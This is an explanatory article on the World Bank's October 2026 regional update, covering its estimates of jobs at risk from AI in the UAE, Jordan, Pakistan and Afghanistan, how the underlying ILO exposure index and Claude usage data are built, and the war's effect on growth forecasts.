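# The World Bank's 2026 estimate of jobs at risk from AI in the UAE, Jordan, Pakistan and Afghanistan

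## What the World Bank reported in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, the World Bank released its twice-yearly economic update for the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, a grouping it abbreviates to MENAAP. *From Divide to Opportunity: AI, Jobs, and Growth* combines forecasts for a region at war with a study of how artificial intelligence may affect work there. The Bank's economists estimated the share of jobs in which AI could do most of the work in place of people. The estimated share was largest in the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, smallest in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and no higher than about 10 percent in any country.

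The Bank attributes this order to the kinds of work people do. High-income economies employ a larger share of their workers in cognitive occupations, according to the Khaleej Times article *UAE, Jordan face largest share of jobs at risk from AI* (2026). These occupations involve working with text, figures and decisions. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech on request, is best at this kind of work, so a country where most people farm, build or drive has fewer jobs at risk from it.

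### The update and the region it covers

The World Bank's *Regional Economic Updates* (2026) page lists six of these reports, which come out shortly before the Spring and Annual Meetings that the Bank holds with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Each MENAAP edition pairs a short-term economic outlook with a theme. The theme was industrial policy in April 2026 and AI in October. The October updates for Africa, East Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia also covered AI.

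Staff under the Bank's chief economist for the region write the update. The French summary of the April edition, *Les enjeux du conflit et des politiques industrielles pour le développement* (World Bank, 2026), carries that office's name. *Jobs and Women* (Gatti, Ozden and colleagues, 2025), the edition from a year earlier, had fourteen authors.

The World Bank's *Challenges of Conflict and Industrial Policies for Development* (2026) lists 21 economies in MENAAP. Six form the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The others are Afghanistan, Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Pakistan, Syria, Tunisia, the West Bank and Gaza, and Yemen.

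Afghanistan and Pakistan, the two countries at the bottom of the AI ranking, are recent additions to the Bank's regional grouping. In April 2024 the Bank still published the series as the *Middle East and North Africa Economic Update*, without those two countries, and it was using the longer name by October 2025. Under the old grouping another economy would have come last, and the gap between top and bottom might have looked smaller.

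The Bank's main claim in this edition is that the region is going through several AI transitions at very different speeds. allAfrica's *Tunisie*, a summary from the day of publication, describes three groups of countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are setting themselves up as producers of AI technology. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Tunisia have technical talent and growing digital sectors, but also large gaps in readiness. In the fragile and conflict-affected economies, AI might ease shortages of skilled staff and improve public services, but intermittent electricity and weak connections hinder this.

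For places like these, the Bank recommends what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools that run on basic phones with poor connections. A farmer might diagnose a crop disease with an app that works offline. The Bank presents small AI as useful while countries build power lines and broadband, not as a substitute for them.

BolNews, in *World Bank* (2026), reported that 14 of the 21 economies have published national AI strategies. According to a second allAfrica article, headed *Tunisie*, the Bank treats it as settled that AI will matter to the region, but regards how fast it will spread and how widely people will share the gains as open questions. The same article lists the fears the Bank acknowledges, with immediate job losses first.

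### The size of the shares

The Bank estimates substitution risk, the share of jobs in occupations where AI could do most of the work, at roughly 0 to 10 percent. It estimates augmentation potential, the share of jobs in which AI could make workers more productive without replacing them, at 13 to 20 percent. The Bank is optimistic largely because even the lowest augmentation estimate is higher than the highest substitution estimate. But it warns that the potential "is far from guaranteed", a line quoted in Khaleej Times.

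Press accounts of the upper limit differ slightly. Khaleej Times reported "no more than about 10 per cent" of jobs, while allAfrica reported less than 10 percent, in the short term. Rounding could explain the difference if the highest estimate was slightly under 10 percent.

The Bank's figures for jobs at risk and for augmentation are most naturally read as ranges across economies, with about 10 percent as the highest value for jobs at risk, although the phrase "less than 10 percent of the region's jobs" sounds like a regional total. The Bank ranked economies against one another, which requires a separate figure for each, and it gave a range of 13 to 20 percent for augmentation, whereas a regional average would be a single number. On this reading, the share of jobs at risk across MENAAP as a whole must be well below 10 percent, because Pakistan, the region's most populous country, ranks near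 the bottom and lowers any average weighted by number of workers.

Khaleej Times named the two economies at each end of the ranking but gave no percentage for any of the four, so its report doesn't show how far apart they are. The UAE and Jordan could be almost level or a point or two apart, and the order in which a headline names them doesn't show which is the case.

The UAE and Jordan may have the largest shares only among the economies the World Bank had the data to measure. Neither Khaleej Times nor allAfrica reported how many of the 21 economies that included. Estimating such a share requires a survey that records people's jobs in enough detail to tell a filing clerk from an office manager. These surveys are hard to run in Libya, Syria and Yemen, which have all spent long stretches of the past fifteen years at war, and some richer states publish little detail about their workforces.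 Missing data for Qatar or Kuwait would weaken the claim most, because their shares would probably be near the top.

Jordan's position near the UAE gives some reason to take this seriously. If high income goes with high risk, the other Gulf states should rank closest to the UAE, but Jordan is a lower-middle-income country. Either Jordanians do more office work than is usual at that income level, or the comparison leaves out Gulf states that would have ranked above Jordan, and both may be true.

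### What "at risk" means

Three terms recur in this kind of research, and news reports tend to run them together.

Exposure, the broadest of these terms, is the degree to which AI could perform or assist with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. A schoolteacher's job is partly exposed because AI can draft lesson plans and mark quizzes but cannot supervise a class. The job is as exposed in a village school without a computer as in a private academy in Dubai, because exposure depends only on the job's tasks.

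Substitution risk, which the Bank also calls automation risk, is narrower. It covers only occupations where AI could do most of the work on its own. A data-entry clerk who copies figures from paper forms into a database is a standard case, because software can handle almost all of the job. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) gave clerical and administrative roles as the typical example in its account of an earlier World Bank study. It added that in poorer countries these are among the better jobs and have historically brought women and young people into decent work.

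A job has augmentation potential when AI can do some of its tasks but not others, so the worker stays and may get more done. A doctor can use AI to read a scan or check a diagnosis, but still has to examine the patient and take responsibility for the treatment. The same is true of a nurse in a remote clinic who uses a decision aid on a basic smartphone, one of the Bank's own examples of small AI.

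Far more jobs are exposed to AI than are at risk of automation, so a headline that confuses the two can double the apparent threat. Dawn reported that 30 to 32 percent of employment in high-income countries is exposed to generative AI, whereas the Bank's *World Development Report 2026* counts 14.2 percent of jobs there as facing automation risk, according to Down To Earth's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*.

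Substitution risk is not a forecast of layoffs either. In an economy with five million jobs, a substitution risk of 10 percent means that half a million people work in occupations where AI could do most of what they do. How many of them lose their jobs depends on factors the percentage leaves out, such as clerks' wages relative to the price of the software, whether the software makes costly mistakes, dismissal law, and whether firms have digital records. Cheaper work can also bring in more customers, in which case a firm may keep its staff and do more business. The estimate would be correct whether all half a million people still had their jobs in five years or most had lost them.

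The World Bank expects AI to affect the short-term outlook in most of the region's economies mainly through higher productivity rather than widespread job losses, according to a bdnews24 article, *Nearly half of the region's people living on under $3 a day* (2026). This is a judgement about adoption over the next few years. It cannot be inferred from the percentages of jobs at risk, which estimate what AI could do without specifying a timeframe.

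Workers outside the 10 percent may also lose income to AI, such as a freelancer in Lahore whose clients abroad start using a chatbot. The percentages also don't show how many workers are affected. Pakistan has roughly twenty times Jordan's population, so 1 percent of Pakistani jobs would be more people than 10 percent of Jordanian jobs. Khaleej Times stated that lower exposure comes from a country's mix of jobs, not from better preparation for AI.

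### The war and the forecasts

Most of the first news coverage in the region concerned the other half of the report. On 28 February 2026 a war broke out around the Gulf that effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 percent of the oil the world consumes and a large trade in liquefied natural gas. In its April edition, the World Bank counted an average of five ships a day passing through between 2 and 22 March, compared with 96 a day in the same weeks of 2025.

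The Bank has cut its 2026 growth forecast for the region twice since January. In January it expected growth of 3.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank forecasts regional contraction as conflict cuts oil output* (2026). In April it expected 1.8 percent, excluding Iran. In October it forecast a contraction of 2.1 percent, after growth of 3.3 percent in 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *البنك الدولي يتوقع تعافي اقتصاد المنطقة إلى 7.8 % في 2027* put the fall since April at 3.9 percentage points, but the two forecasts may not cover the same countries. The April figures showed growth of 4.0 percent for 2025 without Iran, and the lower October figure for the same year suggests that the Bank has included Iran again.

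The Gulf is hit hardest, with the Bank forecasting that the GCC economies will shrink by an average of 4.3 percent in 2026, after growing by 4.4 percent the year before. Oil exporters usually profit when a crisis raises oil prices, but this time they cannot ship enough oil to benefit. The region as a whole, again excluding Iran, would grow by 7.8 percent in 2027, assuming the conflict eases by the end of 2026.

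The IMF is slightly less pessimistic than the World Bank about 2026 but slightly more cautious about when the recovery will come. Ariana News' *IMF forecasts 1.3 percent regional economic contraction in 2026* (2026) reported that the recovery the IMF forecasts depends on the conflict easing in early 2027.

Countries that import their oil have fared better, and the Bank expects them to grow by 4.3 percent in 2026, up from 3.9. It has kept its April forecast for Jordan of 2.7 percent growth in 2026 and 2.9 percent in 2027. Khaberni's *البنك الدولي يبقي توقعات نمو الاقتصاد الأردني عند 2.7% في 2026* (2026) attributed the slight slowdown from 2025 to weaker tourism and higher energy prices, which domestic activity and trade through the port of Aqaba partly offset. For Pakistan, the Bank forecasts growth of 3.7 percent in the fiscal year 2025–26 and 3.8 percent in the next, as BolNews reported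 in *Pakistan* (2026).

The UAE and Jordan, the two economies with the largest shares of jobs at risk from AI, have different growth prospects. The UAE belongs to a group that the Bank expects to shrink in 2026, while Jordan is growing at close to its usual pace. Substitution risk depends on which occupations people hold, and a country's mix of occupations changes slowly, even in a war. But the war makes AI's effect on employment harder to see. If hotels, airlines and offices in the Gulf employ fewer people at the end of 2026 than at the start, the closed strait is the first explanation to consider. The Bank also warned that a long slump in Gulf tourism and construction would reduce the demand for migrant workers and the money they send home, with Pakistan and parts of the Levant especially vulnerable. A Pakistani bricklayer in Dubai could lose his job in such a slump, even though his trade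 is about as safe as any in the AI ranking.

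## How the share of jobs at risk is calculated

Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, score each task for how far generative AI could do it, and combine the scores. They then sort occupations into three groups: those where AI could do most of the work, those where it could help with part of it, and those where it could do neither. Data-entry clerks, for example, count as at risk from AI, and bricklayers as safe. A country's substitution risk is the share of its workers in occupations where AI could do most of the work.

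### Which index the Bank used

News reports on the October update gave its results but didn't name the index used to calculate them. The most likely source is an index that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, built with NASK, a Polish state research institute. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied this index to 135 countries, which together have about two-thirds of the world's employment.

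Winkler is a senior economist at the World Bank and Viollaz a consultant there, and Dawn described their March paper as a background study for the Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. In the paper, about 8 percent of employment worldwide is in occupations that lean towards automation and about 17 percent is in occupations that lean towards augmentation. Both averages fall within the ranges the Bank gave in October. Its three authors also found that poorer countries look less exposed after a correction for what workers there actually do, and Khaleej Times reported the same finding from the October update. The Bank may have revised the scores or added newer surveys after March, so some details of the paper may not apply to the October update.

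The main alternative, the AI Occupational Exposure index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, instead measures how far the abilities an occupation requires overlap with what AI can do. As *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out, the index does not show whether AI would complement or replace the worker, so a judge and a clerk can both score high. Economists at the IMF later added a separate score for complementarity to tell such cases apart.

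A country's figure can be several times higher under one measure than another. Another World Bank report, *Embracing and Shaping Change*, classed as much as 33 percent of occupations in the UAE as highly exposed to AI, according to eTrade for all, a trade information platform. That is more than three times the highest substitution risk in the October update, but the two figures are compatible because exposure is the broader measure.

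### Scoring tasks and sorting occupations

The ILO and NASK started from the 29,753 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) drew a representative sample of these tasks and surveyed 1,640 workers from all the major occupational groups. According to Aix-Marseille University's summary of the study, also titled *Generative AI and Jobs*, experts then compared and revised their judgements over several rounds, and an AI assistant predicted the task scores.

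Each task is scored from 0 to 1. According to the description that eTrade for all reproduces, 0 means generative AI cannot perform the task and 1 means it can perform all of it. The scores are based on people's and models' judgments of how feasible automation is, not on tests of AI systems performing the 29,753 tasks.

Two numbers then summarise each occupation. The mean, μ, is the average of its task scores, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the scores spread around that average. For an occupation with n tasks and scores s₁ to sₙ:

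μ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

σ = √{[(s₁ − μ)² + (s₂ − μ)² + … + (sₙ − μ)²] / n}

Two invented examples show why the spread matters. A records clerk has four tasks, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.70 and the spread is only 0.07, so AI could do most of every task, leaving little that an employer needs the clerk to do. An event organiser's four tasks have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.31. AI could write the invitations and draft the budget, but somebody still has to inspect the hall and deal with the caterer.

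The index uses the mean and the spread together to sort occupations into six categories. Four of these, called gradients, count as exposed. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler interpret the two upper gradients as automation and the two lower ones as augmentation.

| Category | Task scores in the occupation | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Low, with little variation | Neither |
| Minimal exposure | Low overall, with some moderate tasks | Neither |
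| Gradient 1 | Fairly low on average, widely spread | Augmentation |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate on average, mixed across tasks | Augmentation |
| Gradient 3 | High on average, with growing automation risk | Substitution |
| Gradient 4 | Highest on average, with little variation | Substitution |

Most occupations in Gradient 4 are clerical or highly digital and specialised, such as finance and insurance agents. Gradients 1 and 2 include psychologists, office managers and public relations specialists, whose work is largely analysis and dealing with people. Drivers, sales workers and handicraft workers are in Gradient 1.

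The March paper cites some evidence that employers respond to the spread of exposure across tasks as well as the average. A 2025 study of US online platform data by Hampole and colleagues found that demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks rose, but increased as exposure varied more from task to task.

These labels simplify what could happen to a job. Public relations specialists are classed as having augmentation potential, but if AI helps a company's five specialists work faster, the company may decide it needs only four. Some of the Gradient 3 occupations counted as at risk still include tasks that AI does badly, and an employer might redesign the job around those tasks.

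### From occupations to a national percentage

The last step is a weighted sum over all occupations:

substitution risk = sum of (occupation's share of employment × 1 if it is in Gradient 3 or 4, or 0 if it is not)

Augmentation potential is the same sum with a 1 for Gradients 1 and 2.

The hard part of the calculation is getting the employment shares. The index uses the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08), in which longer codes describe more specific occupations. Code 4 covers all clerical support workers, 41 covers general and keyboard clerks, and 4132 covers data-entry clerks. The ILO and NASK defined the gradients for four-digit occupations, so the calculation works best with a survey that codes jobs to four digits.

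Pakistan is the only one of the 21 MENAAP economies in the March paper's list of household surveys. Its 2020 survey has 163,257 observations and uses four-digit occupation codes. For countries not on the list, including the UAE, Jordan and Afghanistan, the economists used the ILO's employment tables, which only have two-digit codes, and filled in the missing detail with data from a "donor" country. An algorithm chose a donor similar to each country in broad occupation shares, internet use, income per person, population and World Bank region.

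This version assigns each two-digit occupation group the share of the donor country's workers in that group who are in Gradient 3 or 4, rather than a 1 or 0. If 40 percent of the donor's business and administration professionals are in those gradients, the calculation assumes 40 percent of the UAE's are too. It doesn't account for whether the UAE employs the same mix of accountants, financial analysts and recruiters as the donor. None of the four-digit surveys came from an Arab country, so the donors for the UAE and Jordan cannot have been neighbours with similar labour markets. If the Bank used the same data in October, the figures for three of the four economies at the ends of its ranking are partly imputed.

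The choice of countries affects the headline even more. The March paper covers ten MENAAP economies: Afghanistan, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan, Tunisia, the UAE, and the West Bank and Gaza. The UAE is the only Gulf Cooperation Council member and the only high-income economy in that group. If the October coverage was the same, the UAE would have been almost certain to rank first, and Jordan would have ranked second in a comparison that left out the other five Gulf states.

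Using different employment data can change the totals by several percentage points, even when the task scores stay the same. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues estimated in their 2025 study that total exposure was 11 percent of employment in low-income countries and 34 percent in high-income ones. The March 2026 paper used the same index with different employment data and got about 15 and 32 percent.

### Why the occupation mix decides the ranking

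The basic calculation gives each occupation the same score in every country, so the share of jobs at risk differs between countries only because of their occupation mix, meaning how their workers are divided among occupations. The table below shows this with two invented countries and four groups of workers. A clerk's job is equally likely to be at risk in both countries, and so is a professional's.

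| Occupation group | Jobs at risk within the group | Share of employment, Country A | Points added, Country A | Share of employment, Country B | Points added, Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 70% | 10% | 7.0 | 2% | 1.4 |
| Professionals | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Farmers | 0% | 10% | 0.0 | 58% | 0.0 |
| Builders | 0% | 50% | 0.0 | 30% | 0.0 |
| All workers | | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 2.4 |

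Country A has a substitution risk of 10 percent, and Country B has a risk of 2.4 percent. The gap of 7.6 percentage points comes entirely from their different mixes of occupations, with 5.6 points from A's larger share of clerks and 2.0 from its larger share of professionals. The calculation does not include how advanced either country's AI is.

Clerical support workers and, to a lesser extent, professionals have the highest exposure. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler write that automation risk rises with national income because these jobs make up a larger share of employment in richer economies. In low-income countries, less than 3 percent of employment is in Gradients 3 and 4. Exposure varies much less between countries for university graduates than for workers in general, presumably because graduates enter similar occupations wherever they live. Total exposure for graduates is 32.5 percent in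 low-income countries and 37.7 percent in high-income ones.

Occupation mix also explains why augmentation potential varies so little across the region. Many of the jobs in Gradients 1 and 2 are common in both rich and poor countries, even where there are almost no office workers. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7 percent of employment in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau. Drivers of cars, taxis and vans make up 1.6 percent in Poland and 1.4 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

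### Correcting for what workers actually do

The task adjustment corrects for differences in the tasks that people with the same job title do in different countries. Before this adjustment, a clerk in Karachi has the same score as a clerk in Warsaw, even though one may spend the day working in a spreadsheet and the other carrying paper files between desks.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used two surveys that ask people what they do at work. The Survey of Adult Skills, part of the PIAAC programme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), supplied data on 31 middle- and high-income countries. The World Bank's STEP survey supplied data on 15 low- and middle-income countries. The questions include how often a person reads manuals, negotiates, or does physical work for long periods. The economists used the answers to build four measures for each occupation in each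 country: computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work, and non-routine interpersonal work. Analytical work here means reading, and solving problems that take at least half an hour of thought.

They then estimated how an occupation's exposure score varies with the four measures, across all 46 countries together:

exposure = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(analytical) + f₄(interpersonal) + error

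Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so the relationship need not be a straight line. The economists used these curves to predict a new score for each occupation in each country from the tasks its workers do there, then averaged the scores, weighting each occupation by its employment.

After the adjustment, exposure rose much more steadily with national income. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore moved up. Even in highly exposed occupations, workers in poorer countries did fewer analytical tasks and more manual ones. Lewandowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different exposure measure and estimation method, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the ILO index.

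The direction of the correction is more certain than its size. STEP covers only urban workers, and on average 38 percent of its respondents did not answer the questions about reading. The economists therefore relied on the questions about computer use, which have the same wording in STEP and PIAAC and which almost everyone answered. They used the PIAAC data to estimate how computer use relates to other tasks, then used that relationship to predict the other tasks in the STEP countries. For the poorer countries, the "analytical work" in the adjustment is therefore largely inferred from how people use computers. An earlier study found a strong correlation between such predictions and the raw STEP answers, which supports the method, but predictions cannot fully replace direct answers.

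The STEP surveys are also older, dating from 2012 to 2016, while the newest PIAAC data run to 2023. Computer use rose from one round to the next in both surveys, so the STEP data may understate how much workers use computers now. The economists acknowledge that part of the gap between rich and poor countries reflects these differences in timing and design.

The task adjustment in the March paper lowers an average exposure score, not the percentage of jobs at risk. The paper does not re-sort occupations into gradients after the adjustment, because sorting requires the spread of task scores as well as the mean, and it leaves that step to studies of single countries. If the Bank followed the same procedure for the October figures, its ceiling of about 10 percent is unadjusted, and the remark that poorer economies look even less exposed comes from a separate calculation.

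Adjusting the percentages for the poorest countries would probably not change them much. Suppose clerks in the invented Country B handle so much paper that only 35 percent of their jobs are at risk instead of 70. The country's total would fall by only 0.7 percentage points, from 2.4 to 1.7 percent, because only one worker in fifty is a clerk.

### Weaknesses of the scores, and the makers' replies

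The scores depend on judgement, so a different judge might have scored the same tasks differently. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested this for Britain by building an exposure index nine times, each time with a different language model as the rater. On average, the two most skilled groups of occupations were 37 percentile points more exposed than the two least skilled, and the gap was at least 31 points with every model. The two most skilled groups were only four points apart, and two models reversed their order. Any sensible rater would probably score a clerk's job as more exposed than a bricklayer's, but the order of two countries with nearly equal totals, as the UAE and Jordan may be, is much less certain.

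In Zawya's account of the launch, the ILO researcher Gmyrek defended the index by saying that combining "human insight, expert review, and generative AI models" had produced a method that others could replicate. The combination protects against the quirks of any single model, but less against errors that workers, experts and models share, such as underestimating how quickly the technology will improve.

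Scores also go out of date. The most cited ones come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Eloundou and colleagues released in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that these scores describe the technology of early 2023, and that people who reuse them often leave out the limits the original researchers stated. The ILO revised its 2023 index in 2025 to account for advances in AI, but the revised scores still describe what looked feasible in 2025. As AI improves, occupations can move from Gradient 2 to Gradient 3, which can raise a country's substitution risk even if its jobs stay the same. One remedy is to re-score the tasks on a schedule. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) describes a regularly updated index that lets users compare any two editions task by task.

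The result is also sensitive to the cut-offs between categories. An occupation with 2 percent of a country's employment adds two percentage points to the share at risk of substitution if it falls just inside Gradient 3, and nothing if it falls just outside. The ILO introduced the four gradients in response to criticism that its 2023 index divided occupations too crudely, into automation, augmentation and a residual "big unknown" category. The gradients give a fuller picture of each occupation, but adding up Gradients 3 and 4 for a headline percentage again counts each occupation as either at risk or not.

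The way tasks are scored can affect the estimate as much as the cut-offs do. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, the choice with the largest effect was how much credit to give tasks that AI can do only after someone connects it to other software. Giving these tasks more credit makes many more workers count as exposed. A stricter rule seems closer to present conditions in countries where few firms have such software.

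Another objection is that most task lists come from rich countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler cite a review of twelve exposure studies by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, which found that most used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The three economists present the ILO index as an improvement because its tasks come from outside the United States and match the international classification directly. But the index uses Poland's official task descriptions, which were written for Polish workplaces, and Poland is also a high-income country.

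Switching from American to Polish tasks makes a moderate difference. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) compared three indices across 130 groups of occupations in India. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.92 between two indices built on US data and 0.81 to 0.83 between each of those and the ILO's. The three indices rank broadly the same occupations as most exposed, but this doesn't show that Indian clerks do the tasks on any of the three lists, because all three lists were based on workplaces in richer countries.

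Finally, the calculation does not include wages, software prices or rates of adoption. The ILO and NASK, which developed the exposure measure, stressed that skills shortages and gaps in infrastructure will make the use of AI differ widely between countries, as eTrade for all reported. Exposure is only one of the inputs economists need to estimate AI's effect on a whole economy. Kose and Stamm (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, list others, including the gain in each exposed task and the speed of adoption.

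Some researchers have tried to build local conditions into the index itself. The SWANA Future of Work Hub's *Contextualized AI Job Exposure Index* (2026) covers South-West Asia and North Africa and accounts for infrastructure, legal obstacles and different rates of adoption. This brings it closer to what most readers want to know, but requires more guesswork. The hub cautions that experts who judge what is technically feasible tend to overstate how much of it firms will adopt. An index that holds the mix of occupations fixed also ignores structural change.

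In the Gulf, the occupation mix could change quickly if the war drives migrant workers home. If 20 of the 50 builders in the invented Country A left, its workforce would shrink from 100 to 80. The same ten jobs would be at risk, but the slump in construction would have raised substitution risk by a quarter, from 10 percent of jobs to 12.5 percent.

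## The United Arab Emirates: the largest share and the widest use of AI

The UAE tops the World Bank's ranking because of its office jobs in the banks, airlines, property firms and ministries of Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Its share of jobs at risk is still about 10 percent or less, because many other workers put up buildings, drive delivery bikes, or cook and clean in private homes, and generative AI could do few of those jobs.

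### An office economy with a large manual workforce

If the World Bank's upper limits of about 10 percent of jobs for substitution and 20 percent for augmentation apply to every country, at least about 70 percent of jobs in the UAE are in neither group.

The UAE has the largest share of jobs at risk from AI in its region, but that share is below the World Bank's 14.2 percent average for high-income economies. This is probably because the UAE employs so many people in construction and domestic service, and few other rich countries employ as many in either.

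The share of jobs at risk can be modest nationally but high among office workers. For example, if half of the UAE's workers had manual or domestic jobs with no risk, a national share of 10 percent would mean that AI could mostly do the jobs of one in five of the remaining workers.

Clerks would make up much of that fifth. Dawoud and Habashy (2026), in *The Emerging 'Hybrid Professional'*, analysed the tasks in 23,739 UAE job advertisements and built an index of how far AI could automate them. Clerical support work scored 53.8 percent, while manual jobs were largely protected from automation. According to ORF ME, the think tank that published the study, professionals were the largest group, and AI would mainly change their core tasks rather than replace them.

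The clerical score measures work, not people. An employer might keep half the clerks, or keep all of them and give them other duties.

Job advertisements also represent office work better than they represent the whole labour market. They record vacancies rather than existing jobs, and agencies recruit many builders and domestic workers directly from their home countries. Professionals may therefore make up a larger share of advertisements than of employment.

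### What the Bank found about AI use

The Bank also looked at how people already use AI. The UAE has the broadest use of AI across occupations in MENAAP, with above-average use in 9 of 22 occupation groups. According to Khaleej Times, these include software, management, sales, arts and media, food preparation and personal care. The Bank links this breadth to the 2017 national AI strategy, which targeted hospitality, retail and logistics as well as technology.

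The link between the strategy and the wide use of AI is plausible but hard to establish. The strategy came five years before ChatGPT, and AI use might have spread just as widely without it in a rich country with a large service sector. The newspaper also did not name transport among its groups, though a push in logistics should be most visible there.

The Bank also estimated the value of the work that AI tools already do or assist, relative to GDP. This ratio is highest in the Gulf, and the UAE's is close to those of Germany and the UK. Khaleej Times gave no percentages and no formula, but one way to build such a ratio is:

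value ratio = (number of work conversations × hours a person would need for each task × hourly wage) / GDP

In a hypothetical country with a GDP of $500 billion, people have 10 million work conversations with AI in a year, each about a task that would take three hours at $20 an hour. The work is worth $600 million, or 0.12 percent of GDP.

A ratio like this measures the value of the work, not the money saved. In a sample from November 2025, Anthropic (2026), the US company that makes the chatbot Claude, estimated that the average task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with Claude, and that Claude succeeded 67 percent of the time. On those averages, the expected saving is about 1.8 hours per task rather than the full 3.1. When Anthropic made a similar correction to its forecast of US productivity growth, the predicted gain fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points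 a year.

Oil lowers the UAE's ratio because it adds a great deal to GDP but employs few people. If the ratio were measured against the non-oil economy alone, it would be even closer to those of Germany and the UK, or might exceed them.

### A million conversations with Claude

The Bank based its estimate of value on one million Claude conversations that Anthropic published. The count of occupation groups very probably comes from the same data, because Anthropic also sorts conversations into 22 groups.

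Anthropic has released several such samples. The Bank most likely used the January 2026 edition, which contains a million conversations drawn at random from free and paid accounts between 13 and 20 November 2025. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, by three of its economists, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, had used data from that week. But Anthropic (2026) published another edition in March, with a million conversations from February, and the Bank may have used that one. Global inequality in use changed little between the two editions, with the top 20 countries' share of all per-capita use rising from 45 to 48 percent.

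Anthropic sorts the conversations by having Claude match each one to a task in the US database O\*NET. Each task belongs to an occupation, and each occupation to one of the 22 major groups in US labour statistics. A request to fix faulty code, for example, counts towards computer and mathematical occupations, as the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) explains. The November sample contained more than 3,000 different work tasks.

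Anthropic uses IP addresses to assign each conversation to a country. It leaves out conversations that come through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. This may exclude more people in the UAE than in Germany, because many UAE residents have used VPNs to get around limits on internet calls.

To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic calculates a usage index:

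usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

A country with 1 percent of Claude use and 0.5 percent of working-age people scores 2. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber found that high-income countries average 2.02, about four times the average for middle-income countries.

Much of this gap follows income. In Anthropic's data, a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7 percent higher Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person of another would have about five times the use per person. The UAE would therefore be well ahead of Pakistan or Egypt even without an AI strategy.

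Income also affects how widely use spreads across occupations. In middle-income countries, technology workers' tasks account for 48 percent of Claude use and teaching tasks for 24 percent, leaving 28 percent for all other groups. Use is more even in high-income countries. Most of MENAAP is middle-income or poorer, so a high-income member like the UAE should have one of the region's broadest patterns of use even without its 2017 strategy. Comparing the UAE with Qatar or Kuwait, which are also rich, would be a fairer test of the strategy.

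### How far one chatbot can stand for a country

Anthropic's method classifies a task by the occupation of the people who usually do it, not the user's own occupation, so a banker in Dubai who asks Claude how to cook biryani adds to the count for food preparation. Only 46 percent of the conversations in the November sample were for work, while 35 percent were personal and 19 percent were for coursework. The personal share was highest in rich countries.

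Unless the Bank kept only work conversations, the above-average use it found in food preparation may show that people in the UAE cook with Claude's help at home, not that restaurants have adopted it. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) classed more than 80 percent of conversations that produced a recipe as personal. Requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m., when they were 2.3 times as common as average. The result for personal care could have the same problem. The result for sales is easier to believe, because 80 percent of the conversations that produced marketing content were for work.

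The UAE's above-average use of AI for management is more surprising. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber found that managers' jobs are highly exposed to AI but that managers' tasks make up relatively little of its use. They suggest that managers may worry about confidential decisions or lack the time to experiment. The UAE result could mean that these problems hold its managers back less, although the average is low.

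Another problem is that some occupation groups may have very few conversations. If the UAE supplied 0.5 percent of the sample, it would have 5,000 conversations. An occupation group with 0.5 percent of those would have 25, and chance could easily move that number up or down by five. The group could go from below average to above average in a different week without any change in how people work.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic also removes any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. This can remove the rarer tasks from countries with little Claude traffic, making their use look narrower than it is. The UAE's lead in breadth may come partly from having more conversations than Tunisia or Lebanon.

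The UAE's rank depends on the product and the measure. Microsoft ranks the country first in the world, with 70.1 percent of working-age people using AI in the first quarter of 2026, against a global average of 17.8 percent (*UAE tops global AI adoption rankings as workplace usage crosses 70%*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The figure counts working-age people who use AI, whether or not they use it at work, although the headline calls it workplace usage. Stanford University's AI Index puts adoption at above 54 percent in the UAE and 61 percent in Singapore, according to *UAE among top nations for AI adoption and talent amid investment boost* (Khan, 2026). The World Bank places the UAE in the top ten for ChatGPT adoption, according to *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* (Ata, August 2026).

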